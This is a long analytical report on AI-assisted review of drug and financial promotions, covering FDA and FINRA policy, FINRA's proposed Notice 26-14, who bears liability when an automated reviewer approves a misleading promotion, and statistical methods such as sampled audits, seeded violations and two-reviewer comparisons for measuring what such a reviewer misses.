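On 9 September 2025, the day of its large wave of letters, FDA announced that it was "already implementing AI and other tech-enabled tools" to monitor and review drug advertisements. AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising* points out that FDA gave no further details. The tools may have found the advertisements, drafted the objections, or played almost no part in those letters.

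Some outside lawyers suspected that FDA was using AI to make up for lost staff. FDA's promotion office had lost many employees in April 2025, and FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Crackdown on Deceptive Ads* asked whether the software was supposed to replace them. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* (2025) warned that relying on AI could introduce factual errors into the letters. The firm also noticed that the directors of FDA's drug and biologics centres had signed the letters, which the heads of specialist offices normally sign. This suggests a change in how FDA vetted its allegations, but it isn't evidence that a model wrote the letters.

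If a model's mistake got into a letter, the company would have to persuade FDA to correct it, and the letter would usually be public in the meantime. Latham & Watkins explain that courts don't treat warning letters and untitled letters as final agency action, so a company can't challenge one in court. Human review inside FDA therefore matters even though, as far as anyone knows, the AI only helps to select or examine advertisements.

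FDA's plans may also have changed since then. In July 2026, Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain.

In its July 2026 notice, FINRA wrote that it is "exploring ways to leverage technologies, including AI" to make its reviews of firms' communications more efficient and effective. It didn't describe a tool or say what decisions a tool might make.

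If a model only set the order in which FINRA's staff read filings, a mistake would delay a review. But if it wrote the staff's replies to firms and nobody checked them, FINRA could tell a firm that a misleading advertisement was compliant. Most of the advertisements would already be in use, but the reply would give the firm good reason to reuse the wording. The firm's own automated reviewer may already have made the same mistake.

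FINRA could test a model for such errors before relying on it. Past decisions by FINRA staff would suit this test better than FDA's published letters, because the decisions cover compliant communications as well as violations.

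## Who is answerable when an automated reviewer approves a misleading promotion?

When an automated reviewer approves a misleading promotion, the regulated firm answers for it, just as it would if a person had approved it. FINRA tells brokers that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generated them. It is harder to say whether the firm has also broken the rules on supervision, and whether anyone inside the firm is personally to blame.

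### One bad promotion, two duties

A broker-dealer has separate duties for what it publishes and how it supervises. The content rule bans misleading communications, and FINRA can enforce it without showing that anyone meant to mislead or was careless. The supervision rule, Rule 3110, requires a supervisory system that is "reasonably designed" and tailored to the firm's business. According to FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for member firms on generative AI, a firm that relies on such tools for supervision may need procedures that address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

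Suppose two brokers publish the same advertisement for a bond fund after the same automated reviewer approves it, and the advertisement leaves out the sales charge. One broker had tested the reviewer on advertisements with missing charges, asked staff to read a sample of the advertisements it approved, and corrected the mistakes they found. The other had used the reviewer without checking its work. Both have broken the content rule, but probably only the second has broken the supervision rule.

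| | Published nothing misleading | Published one misleading promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable supervision | No breach | Breach of the content rule |
| Poor supervision | Breach of the supervision rule | Breach of both |

A broker with an untested reviewer can be in breach before anything goes wrong (the lower left cell), although a regulator is unlikely to notice until something does.

Federal securities law takes a similar approach to individual supervisors. A supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and she carried out her duties under them with no reason to think that others were ignoring theirs. A first false pass may therefore be excusable, but the next is much harder to excuse if the careful broker has learned that its reviewer misses sales charges and keeps using it unchanged.

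The firm needs records to show which broker it resembles. In its guidance on generative AI, FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version was in use and when, and having people check the outputs regularly. It also warns that the multi-step reasoning of AI agents can be hard to trace afterwards. A firm can ignore these suggestions without automatically breaking a rule. But a broker would struggle to prove that it had supervised anything if its software didn't save its findings, and Veeva's tool for drug companies doesn't save them by default.

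Brokers currently must also get retail communications approved before use. If a communication needs a principal's approval and only software has approved it, the firm has broken the rule even if every word is accurate. FINRA has proposed removing this requirement for most retail communications.

### What Notice 26-14 would change

FINRA published the proposal, Regulatory Notice 26-14, on 9 July 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls it one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise the review of brokers' communications.

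Each firm would write procedures setting out which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that communications meet the content standards, which would not change. If a firm released some material without prior review, it would also have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, monitor what they publish and follow up on problems. It would have to keep evidence of all this and give it to FINRA on request. Brokers already work under much the same standard when they write to institutional investors.

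FINRA lists eight factors for a firm to consider when it sorts retail communications by risk:

- how complex the product is, and how well the firm and its staff know it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including paid promoters
- whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services
- whether the product comes from an affiliate or another company
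- whether the communication appears tailored to a particular audience or person
- whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and the method of distribution
- any history of problems that the firm's own reviews or regulators have found with particular products, services or methods

All eight concern the promotion, the people behind it or the firm's past problems, and none covers how often the reviewer makes mistakes. The list is open-ended, so a firm could add the reviewer's error rate, and FINRA says a firm may consider the qualifications of the people who validate an AI tool. But a firm could consider all eight without learning whether its automated reviewer can detect that a promotion omits a fee.

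Using past problems to judge risk could mislead a firm. If the reviewer misses a certain kind of violation, few problems of that kind will be recorded. The firm may then classify similar promotions as low-risk and check them less, making it less likely to discover what the reviewer missed. A clean history is good evidence of low risk only if someone other than the reviewer has looked for violations.

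Principals would still review retail research reports before first use and approve any communication before the firm files it with FINRA. However, a firm has 10 business days after first use to file most fund advertisements. If its procedures treated such an advertisement as low-risk, the firm could publish it once the software approved it and have a principal approve it up to two weeks later. Funds and other investment companies account for most of the filings FINRA receives, so for much of this material the change could delay a principal's review without removing it.

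Under the notice, FINRA would also drop a list of specific disclosures for communications that recommend securities. At the moment a broker must disclose, for example, whether it is a market maker for the security (a firm that regularly buys and sells it) and whether the communication's author has a financial stake in it. FINRA would rely instead on its general content standards and a rule that any reference to a past recommendation must be fair and balanced. This would give firms more freedom but make an automated reviewer's job harder, because a model can check for a listed disclosure more reliably than it can judge whether a promotion without that disclosure is unbalanced.

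### FINRA's reasons, and what it concedes

Part of FINRA's case is unrelated to AI. The current rule exempts interactive content on social media but not static content, and the two have become hard to tell apart. A post that only its author can edit is static in one sense, but customers may be able to comment on it or share it within seconds. FINRA also thinks the distinction is a poor guide to risk. An unqualified influencer paid by a broker to praise a product can mislead people in either format.

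The standard that applies to AI-generated material can depend on facts nobody knows when the software writes the message, such as how many customers will receive it. Written material that reaches 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days is correspondence, which a firm can supervise more flexibly. If it reaches more, it is a retail communication, and a principal may have had to approve it beforehand, depending partly on whether it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's services. A chatbot can produce thousands of such messages before a principal reads any of them.

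FINRA also reports a complaint from commenters and others that pre-use approval is "incongruous with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve retail communications". In its view, generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system, provided that firms have "vetted, tested and monitored" them. The notice sets no minimum for vetting, testing or monitoring, and it does not state outright that software may replace a principal's judgement. FINRA describes written procedures for review by a qualified principal, with flexibility over which communications need approval before use. A firm could read that as permission to use an automated approver for low-risk material and have a principal check a sample afterwards.

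FINRA admits that its proposal "may reduce oversight of some communications", but argues that principals could spend the time they save on riskier promotions. That is plausible, but firms are not required to use the time that way. The notice counts reduced review time as an operational saving, and a firm could employ fewer principals instead.

A second concession concerns fund advertisements that contain the fund company's own performance rankings. Firms now file these before use and wait for FINRA's response, which took an average of 17 business days across all pre-use filings in 2025. Under the proposal, they could publish first and file within 10 business days. FINRA accepts that investors may then act on misleading information before anyone corrects it, but calls the risk low because about 13 percent of these filings were noncompliant, compared with 24 percent of all pre-use filings.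 The comparison is weak because first-year firms inflate the 24 percent. The 13 percent is also higher than the roughly 10 percent for fund advertisements that firms already file after use.

FINRA's proposal is stricter on new firms, which must currently file in advance during their first year of membership. About 60 percent of those filings arrived more than 91 business days after the firm joined. FINRA would start the year on the date of the first filing, so a firm could no longer use up part of the period by not filing.

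### The comments

Comments came in until 11 September 2026, and several people who work in or around the industry support the change. One of them, Mannello, is a senior advertising supervision principal, and the rule would require signatures from people in his kind of job less often. He thinks the proposal preserves firms' supervisory obligations while allowing for differences in risk between promotions.

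Sarthak Gupta (2026), in *Re: Regulatory Notice 26-14*, argues that firms should supervise the model that produces their communications, with tests, monitoring and independent criticism of the kind banks apply to their own models. Gupta, who works on financial models and wrote in a personal capacity, thinks that reviewing one message is a reasonable control when a person wrote it, but "theater" when a model has produced ten thousand. He is writing about systems that draft communications, but the argument applies at least as well to a system that approves them. Individual messages still matter, though, because an investor who buys a bond fund because of one misleading advertisement has lost money even if the firm's advertisements are accurate on average.

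Collins also supports the proposal, but asks how it would work in practice. If a broker's representative produces a large number of podcasts, must the firm review every episode to decide how risky each one is, or can it rely on a documented sample? Risk-based review is difficult here because the firm can assess some of FINRA's factors, such as the medium, without listening to an episode, but someone has to listen to know whether it recommends an investment. A model could do the sorting, but it would then decide which episodes no principal hears. The firm would therefore have an automated approver, and any episode it wrongly exempted from review would be a false pass.

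SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, had already asked FINRA to modernise the rule so that firms could use technology to communicate better with investors, for instance by translating account-opening documents.

Investor advocates and state regulators have stated their concerns most clearly in letters on related subjects. In response to FINRA's general review, NASAA (2025), the association of state securities regulators, asked for "narrow and targeted" changes that put investor protection first. PIABA (2025), an association of lawyers who represent investors, objected to relying on remote surveillance and technological tools to supervise brokers in small offices, where it thinks misconduct is easier to hide. Neither letter is about Notice 26-14, which came a year later, but PIABA's doubt about whether software can replace an on-site supervisor would also apply to an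 automated approver.

Both groups also opposed a separate amendment to the same rule, which lets brokers show retail investors projected performance and targeted returns. NASAA (2026) notes that FINRA's 2023 version would have confined projections to institutions and certain wealthy investors. According to FindKnowDo, the association said it could not support the new version without better safeguards in the text of the rule. PIABA opposed an amended version in July 2026, arguing that projections of returns are inherently misleading in most circumstances. The SEC approved the change anyway (Almazora, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, 2026). Brokers' reviewers, human or automated, could usually just reject projections in the past, but they will now have to judge whether each one is fair.

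Notice 26-14 is at an earlier stage. FINRA's board has to approve a final text, which then goes to the SEC for another round of comments and a decision. As of early December 2026, FINRA does not appear to have filed a final text with the SEC, so principals must still approve retail communications before use. The SEC published the projections amendment in February, and its approval was reported about eight months later, in October. At a similar pace, pre-use approval would end no earlier than the second half of 2027.

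Some signs suggest that the SEC will be receptive. In September 2026 it approved a wider exception from principal approval for the way investment advisers divide bulk orders among accounts. FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026) cites the "limited utility" of such approval in an automated environment. However, the precedent is not close, because dividing an order is more mechanical than judging an advertisement. FINRA is also drafting guidance on the use of AI tools under its rules. Its policy agenda lists a September roundtable on the subject and further work in the fourth quarter of 2026 and after.

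### Drug promotion in the United States

American drug law has no equivalent of the principal or of Rule 3110 for advertising, and the Purolea letter did not create one. FDA sends its letters to the company, and the test is whether the promotion misleads.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets civil penalties for false or misleading advertising of prescription drugs to consumers, and the size of a penalty depends partly on whether qualified medical, regulatory and legal reviewers examined the advertisement before it ran. Review can therefore reduce the penalty, but it doesn't excuse the violation. To get that reduction, a company that had replaced its reviewers with a model would have to argue that the model counted as a qualified reviewer, which seems hard to do.

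Individuals can be liable too. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain over rodents in a warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. Under this doctrine, an executive who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation of the Act, and failed to, can be guilty of a misdemeanour without having known about it. Prosecutors applied it to promotion in 2007, when three executives of Purdue Frederick, including its chief lawyer and its former medical director, pleaded guilty to misbranding after the company had promoted OxyContin as less addictive than other opioids. Such prosecutions are rare, and an ordinary untitled letter does not lead to one. But because liability depends on the power to prevent a violation, an executive who authorised an automated approver could not escape it merely by pointing out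 that no person had read the advertisement.

### Britain and the European Union

British drug companies have less freedom to automate approval, because a named signatory must certify each promotion. A company can give the signatory a model's report, but the model can't sign. Companies must tell the regulator and the body that administers the code who their signatories are. If a complaint is upheld, the ruling is against the company rather than the signatory. But a signatory who is a doctor or pharmacist could in principle also face her profession's disciplinary body for certifying something she had not read.

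British financial regulation attaches personal responsibility higher up. A promotion must be fair, clear and not misleading, and a firm that approves one for an outside business must withdraw its approval if it later finds that the promotion falls short. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager also has a written statement of what she is responsible for. The Financial Conduct Authority can take action against her if three things are true:

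- the firm broke a rule
- she was responsible for the activity in which it happened
- she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach

The last condition resembles the American duty to supervise, and the burden of proof is on the regulator. The manager would be in trouble if she had never asked how often the automated reviewer made mistakes, but she would not have to show that it made none. The Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing framework, so this duty is probably its main way to hold someone to account for an automated approver.

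The EU AI Act contains the most explicit duty of human oversight, but promotional review almost certainly falls outside it. The duty applies to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Checking advertisements is not on the list. Even when an advertisement is for a medicine or a loan, the system only decides whether the wording is acceptable and does not determine who gets treated or who can borrow.

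A firm could still bring its reviewer under the Act by using it for another purpose. The list covers systems for monitoring and evaluating employees, so if a drug company used the number of flags per draft to rate its copywriters, the reviewer could count as a high-risk system for a reason unrelated to misleading patients.

The Act's requirements are worth knowing even where they don't apply. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The organisation using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For promotional review in the EU, older and less specific law applies. For instance, a company that markets a medicine must have a scientific service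 in charge of information about it and must make sure its advertising complies with the rules.

### What the vendor owes

A firm that loses money over a wrongly approved promotion may want to recover it from the review tool's vendor. Contracts for specialised review tools are mostly private, but the companies that supply the underlying models publish their standard terms. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 made the customer responsible for judging whether an output was accurate and suitable for its purpose. With some exceptions, they limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months.

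Such a cap leaves the firm with nearly all of the loss. Titan, the investment adviser that advertised returns of up to 2,700 percent, paid about $1.04 million in penalties and repayments. No AI was reported to be involved. But if a firm lost that much because of a tool that cost it $60,000 a year, a cap of twelve months' fees would let it recover less than 6 percent, and only after showing that the vendor had broken the contract. A vendor that promised a tool to assist reviewers, but no particular catch rate, may not have broken it.

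Regulators don't let a firm pass its duties on to a vendor. FINRA's guidance on generative AI refers firms to an earlier notice about their supervisory obligations when they outsource work. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product from December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not reimburse a company for a fine. The firm's best protection is probably to negotiate, before it signs a contract, for access to test results, advance notice of model changes and records it can keep. It would also need these to show that its supervision was reasonable.

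### The named signatory

If a firm must answer for its automated reviewer, requiring a person's name on every approval is one simple way to make someone take that responsibility seriously. The main objection is that this person may become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that human operators of highly automated systems can absorb the blame for failures over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

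A signatory could be blamed for errors she had little chance of catching. Suppose a firm's software drafts and reviews 300 promotions a day, and one principal signs them all. In an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. She didn't choose the model or set its threshold, and its report lists no problems. The experiments on deference suggest that she will miss much of what the model missed. When one of the promotions turns out to be misleading, the firm can point to her signature, discipline her and leave the software unchanged. That is unfair to her, and her signature also does harm by making the system look supervised.

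A person who faces personal consequences for her approvals will refuse to sign off on 300 promotions she can't check properly. She will ask for test results, more time or fewer promotions, and the firm must provide them or find someone more reckless. The firm's own liability may not have this effect. If it expects to be caught rarely, it can treat the occasional penalty as a cost of doing business, but an individual can't absorb the loss of her career that way.

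When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated Britain's senior managers regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed reported that the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is some evidence that liability affects how people act, but firms might be expected to give their regulator that answer. The finding also concerns banks and insurers in general, and senior managers, who control budgets and can change a system they distrust. It is poor evidence for how liability affects someone who signs promotions all day.

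The comments on Notice 26-14 show that the two roles are easy to confuse. ICFDT (2026), a body that certifies professionals in derivatives trading, supports ending mandatory pre-use approval but wants firms to record who performed or supervised the validation of AI-generated material. Otherwise, it predicts, firms will assess the qualifications of "whoever pressed the button". ICFDT sells credentials to people who oversee AI, and discloses this interest. Its proposal is sensible, since a record of who checked something is useful to any later investigation. But "performed or supervised" could mean the person who ran the check or the person who decided how much checking the firm would pay for. If the record includes only one name, it is more convenient for the firm to list the junior person.

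FINRA addressed a similar problem in a 2022 notice about chief compliance officers. They are liable for supervision failures only if the firm gave them supervisory responsibility and they failed to carry it out reasonably. FINRA's reasons for not charging an officer include insufficient staff, budget or training, and competing duties that left too little time. If it applied the same reasoning to the principal with 96 seconds per promotion, she would have a good defence, and attention would turn to the executive who set her workload.

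Personal liability seems most likely to improve checking when it falls on the person who can fund that checking. Requiring someone to sign off on each promotion can still be worthwhile if she checks the material against the label or prospectus and can reject it without penalty. Otherwise, her signature mainly determines who takes the blame.

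## How can a firm measure what its automated reviewer misses?

A firm soon learns about its automated reviewer's false flags, but nobody routinely checks the promotions that pass. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example checks 10,000 promotions in a year instead of 1,000. As before, 10 percent break the rules, close to the rate FINRA found, and the reviewer correctly judges 90 percent of the violating promotions and 90 percent of the compliant ones. It catches 900 violations, misses 100 and raises 900 false flags. Of the 8,200 promotions that pass, 1.2 percent break the rules.

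The firm's ordinary records show only that people confirmed half of the 1,800 flags. A reviewer that caught 450 violations and raised 450 false flags would have the same confirmation rate, but it would have missed 550 violations instead of 100.

Regulators find some false passes, but rarely and late. The median firm that filed communications with FINRA from 2023 to 2025 filed eight. If 1.2 percent of a firm's published material breaks the rules, the chance that eight filings include at least one violation is about 9 percent. FINRA's reviews of material already in use have become faster, but in 2023 they took 38 business days on average.

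Counting complaints is a poor way to measure what a reviewer misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its policies. That share correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. The correlation may be weaker still for misleading advertisements, because a patient who never learns that Ostrivane requires methotrexate would not know to complain.

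The firm's records can also be misleading when the violation rate changes. The table shows a reviewer with the same error rates when 10 percent of promotions break the rules and when 2 percent do.

| Of 10,000 promotions | 10% violate | 2% violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 900 | 180 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 20 |
| False flags | 900 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 16% |
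| Promotions passed | 8,200 | 8,840 |
| Share of passed promotions that violate | 1.2% | 0.2% |

At the lower rate, staff handle more than five false flags for every real violation and may think the reviewer has got worse, even though it misses far fewer violations than before. Test results can mislead in the same way. In a test by Purpura and colleagues at Capital One, half of the items were violations, and 64 percent of the best model's flags were correct. If 10 percent of the items had been violations and the model's error rates had stayed the same, only about 17 percent of its flags would have been correct.

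### Auditing a random sample

A firm can measure this most directly by having experts read a random sample of the promotions that passed. Suppose they read 300 and find no violations. If 1 percent of passed promotions broke the rules, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The firm therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1 percent, or some 80 bad promotions among the 8,200. As a rule of thumb, if experts find no violations in *n* promotions, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would require reading 3,000 promotions and finding no violations.

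In the example, a sample of 300 passed promotions would contain between three and four violations on average. If the experts find four, the best estimate is that 1.3 percent of passed promotions break the rules, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.4 percent. The reviewer could therefore have missed between 30 and 280 violations. Since people confirmed 900 catches, its catch rate could be from 76 to 97 percent. When only 2 percent of all promotions break the rules, experts who check 300 passes will find no violations about half the time.

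A firm can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling risky promotions more heavily. Suppose 1,200 of the 8,200 passed promotions concern high-risk products. The experts read 200 of these and find six violations, then read 100 of the other 7,000 and find one. The estimated total is 6/200 × 1,200 + 1/100 × 7,000, or 106 violations. Treating the 300 promotions as a simple random sample would give 7/300 × 8,200, or about 191.

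Pinterest does something similar every day, using the number of views and a model's risk score to set each item's chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that, for the same number of reviews, adding the risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. In the example, one low-risk promotion accounts for two-thirds of the estimate, so finding none or two would change the total greatly. In the Pinterest simulation, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the uncertainty by 46 percent, while extreme use made it almost three times as wide as moderate use did.

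### When the auditor makes mistakes

An auditor's false flags can inflate the measured violation rate, because nearly all the promotions she reads are compliant. Suppose she catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly objects to 2 percent of compliant promotions. If she read all 8,200 passed promotions, she would report 90 of the 100 real violations and 162 false ones. The measured rate would be 3.07 percent, about two and a half times the true rate of 1.22 percent.

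A standard correction subtracts the expected false flags. If *p* is the measured rate, *r* the auditor's catch rate and *f* her false-flag rate, the true rate is (*p* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). Here that gives (0.0307 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 1.2 percent.

The correction works only if the firm knows *f* precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a test, the model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. That is 3.2 percent, but with so few pairs the true rate could be from under 1 percent to about 9 percent. A firm whose auditor was tested on so few cases couldn't tell a violation rate of 1.2 percent from zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that the correction doesn't remove the uncertainty from a small test, and that it still assumes the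 test resembles the material being measured.

For a small audit, a simpler solution is to have other experts check every violation the auditor reports, which would be only about nine in a sample of 300. This removes most of the false flags but doesn't find the violations she missed.

A firm could also use a second model as the auditor and have people check a sample of its verdicts. The sample needs to contain enough violations to estimate how many the auditor misses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement with people labelling as few as 20 of 2,000 items. If a tenth of the items were violations, those 20 would include about two, which is too few.

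The measured violation rate also depends on which model the firm uses as its auditor. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, the share of violations that Claude Opus 4.6 caught was 14 percentage points lower than a single trained human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. A firm that switched its auditor from Claude to Gemini could see its measured violation rate rise sharply even if its promotions had not changed.

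### Planting known violations

In an audit of passed promotions, experts spend most of their time on compliant material. A firm can measure the catch rate more efficiently by planting violations in the queue, called seeded violations, and counting how many the reviewer catches. If it catches 90 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 83 to 94 percent. Combined with the 900 confirmed catches, this implies between about 60 and 180 missed violations, a narrower range than the 300-item audit gave.

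The estimate is accurate only if the seeded violations are as hard to catch as real ones. Having a model write and confirm them, as Purpura and colleagues did for their test items, takes little work, but it leaves out violations that models can't recognise, which are the ones the firm most needs to know about. Old violations that the reviewer caught also leave out the kinds it misses. Better seeds are false passes found in audits, and violations that regulators or human reviewers found without the model's help.

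If people read the promotions that the model passes, they need a separate test, because only about 10 of every 100 violations planted at the start of the process would reach them. The firm can instead plant violations that the model is known to miss in the queue after the model's check. Either way, it must remove every planted violation before publication, including those that nobody caught.

A firm can rerun the same seeds after each model update to detect one-sided shifts. But it shouldn't use those seeds to adjust the prompt, or the reviewer may improve only on them.

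### Threat images at airports

Seeding is best documented in airport security, where screeners check X-ray images of bags and real bombs and guns are extremely rare. Threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, or shows the screener an X-ray of a whole bag with a weapon inside. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial.

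*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed rules for these systems. In the version in force in January 2020, the screener must get no warning that a test image is coming. The system must store each screener's results for at least 12 months. The library of whole-bag images must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same one twice in 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

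*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the projected threats. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. About a third looked unrealistic, either because the weapon was oddly placed or because no terrorist would have hidden it there, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 percent of the images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8 percent of those with it inside a bag. Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the 88 percent probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better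 on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

Seeded promotions could have the same flaw. If someone adds "guaranteed to work" to an otherwise careful drug brochure, a reviewer may catch it because it looks out of place, whereas a real violation usually fits the copy around it.

Projected threats are also meant to keep screeners alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea with students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, participants looked for a T or an O, both of which were rare. Some participants also saw added trials that always contained a target, which was the same letter in 80 percent of them. Detection of that letter in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could easily be chance.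 In a related experiment, eye tracking showed that people had begun to look towards shapes resembling the letter used most often in the added trials, which may explain the difference.

A firm that seeds mostly exaggerated claims may therefore train its reviewers to look for those. It is unknown whether seeded omissions would help people notice other omissions, because a missing fact leaves nothing in the text to look for. Telling people about the seeds they miss still seems worthwhile. In the same experiment, participants who got feedback on the extra trials did better overall, and only they improved somewhat on the letter that rarely appeared in those trials.

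The number of seeds matters too. In the example, adding 100 seeds to the 8,200 passed promotions would raise the share of violations from 1.2 percent to only 2.4 percent. Raising it to 10 percent would take 800 seeds, which would increase the reading by about 10 percent.

Evidence from real workplaces is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted threat projection detected more threats than those that had not, but US performance data are classified. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Seeds can still show when attention drops, even if they do little to improve it. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from an aviation security research centre, describes a study in which projected threats revealed a drop in detection after ten minutes when the workload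 was high.

### Comparing two independent reviews

A firm can also estimate how much the model misses by having a person review the same promotions without seeing the model's verdicts. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose a person reads a random 1,000 of the 10,000 promotions, including 100 that break the rules. The model catches 90 of these and the person catches 70. If their errors are independent, they have 63 catches in common. The firm doesn't know there are 100 violations, but it can see that the model caught 63 of the person's 70, or 90 percent. Dividing the model's 90 catches by 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 violations. The two reviewers found 97 between them, which leaves about three that neither found.

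This calculation fails when the reviewers tend to miss the same violations, as people and models often do. Suppose both catch 68 instead of 63. The model now appears to catch 68 of 70, or 97 percent, and the estimated total falls to about 93. The two reviewers have found 92 violations, so the firm would conclude that they missed one at most, when they actually missed eight.

Running the same model twice would make the firm underestimate missed violations even more, since both runs would miss mostly the same ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore treats repeated verdicts from one model as correlated. The firm will instead overestimate what both reviewers missed if a lawyer looks mainly for missing disclaimers and the model mainly checks claims against the label, because they will catch fewer of the same violations than independent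 reviewers would.

When the two reviewers probably share blind spots, the result is best read as a lower limit on the number of violations. The method still has an advantage over seeding because the person may find a kind of violation that nobody thought to plant.

### Splitting the results

An overall catch rate of 90 percent can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that of 1,000 violations, 800 are false or unsupported claims and 200 are omissions. The reviewer catches 780 of the claims and 120 of the omissions. Its overall rate is 90 percent, but it catches only 60 percent of omissions, which account for 80 of its 100 misses.

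A test with 100 seeds in the same proportions would include only 20 omissions. If the reviewer caught 12 of them, the 95 percent interval would run from 39 to 78 percent, which is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to trust it with omissions. If the test had 100 omissions and the reviewer caught 60, the interval would narrow to between 50 and 69 percent. The firm should therefore plant enough seeds of each important kind, then weight the results by how common each kind is in real promotions. Without the weighting, a test with equal numbers of claims and omissions would give an average of 79 percent in this example instead of 90.

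A firm also needs to split its results by product, because one group can distort the overall rate, as first-year firms did in FINRA's figures. Here too, rates for small groups are uncertain. If only 15 of 300 audited promotions are for drugs with boxed warnings, and none of the 15 breaks the rules, the violation rate for promotions of those drugs could still be as high as 18 percent.

Counting missed promotions gives a flyer for 40 people the same weight as an advertisement seen by a million. Pinterest avoids this by measuring the share of views that go to violating content. A firm could do the same, but it would also have to consider severity, since a missing infection warning can do more harm than a formatting error that reaches far more people.

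### When experts disagree

All of these measurements depend on someone deciding which promotions break the rules. Experts don't always agree, and when violations are rare, even a few disputes can change the result. If an audit of 300 passed promotions turns up three that one expert would reject and another would approve, the estimated violation rate is either zero or 1 percent, depending on which expert decides.

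No one appears to have published how often experts who review drug or securities promotions agree with each other. The closest figure is FINRA's 10 percent noncompliance rate, which covers only promotions that principals had already approved.

How much reviewers agree also depends on the question they are asked. When the airport screeners rated X-ray images, their reliability score was 0.94 out of a perfect 1 for how cluttered a bag was, but 0.04 for whether the weapon looked distorted. Promotional reviewers would probably agree more on whether a page states a fee than on whether its risks are prominent enough, so a firm should measure agreement on each question separately.

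A high rate of raw agreement can hide frequent disagreement about which promotions to reject. Suppose two experts each reject 100 of 1,000 promotions, and 70 of those are rejected by both. They agree on 94 percent of the promotions, mostly because both approve most promotions. But of the 130 that at least one of them rejected, they agree on only 54 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which here is 82 percent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

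*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) uses kappa to diagnose problems. A low value suggests that the policy is unclear or that reviewers need training. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the expert verdicts, they have probably all misunderstood the policy in the same way. Pinterest's experts label a reference set and settle its disputed cases, and each verdict is tied to a version of the policy. Pinterest deliberately adds unusual content that the set lacks, so the set is good for testing reviewers but can't show how common violations are.

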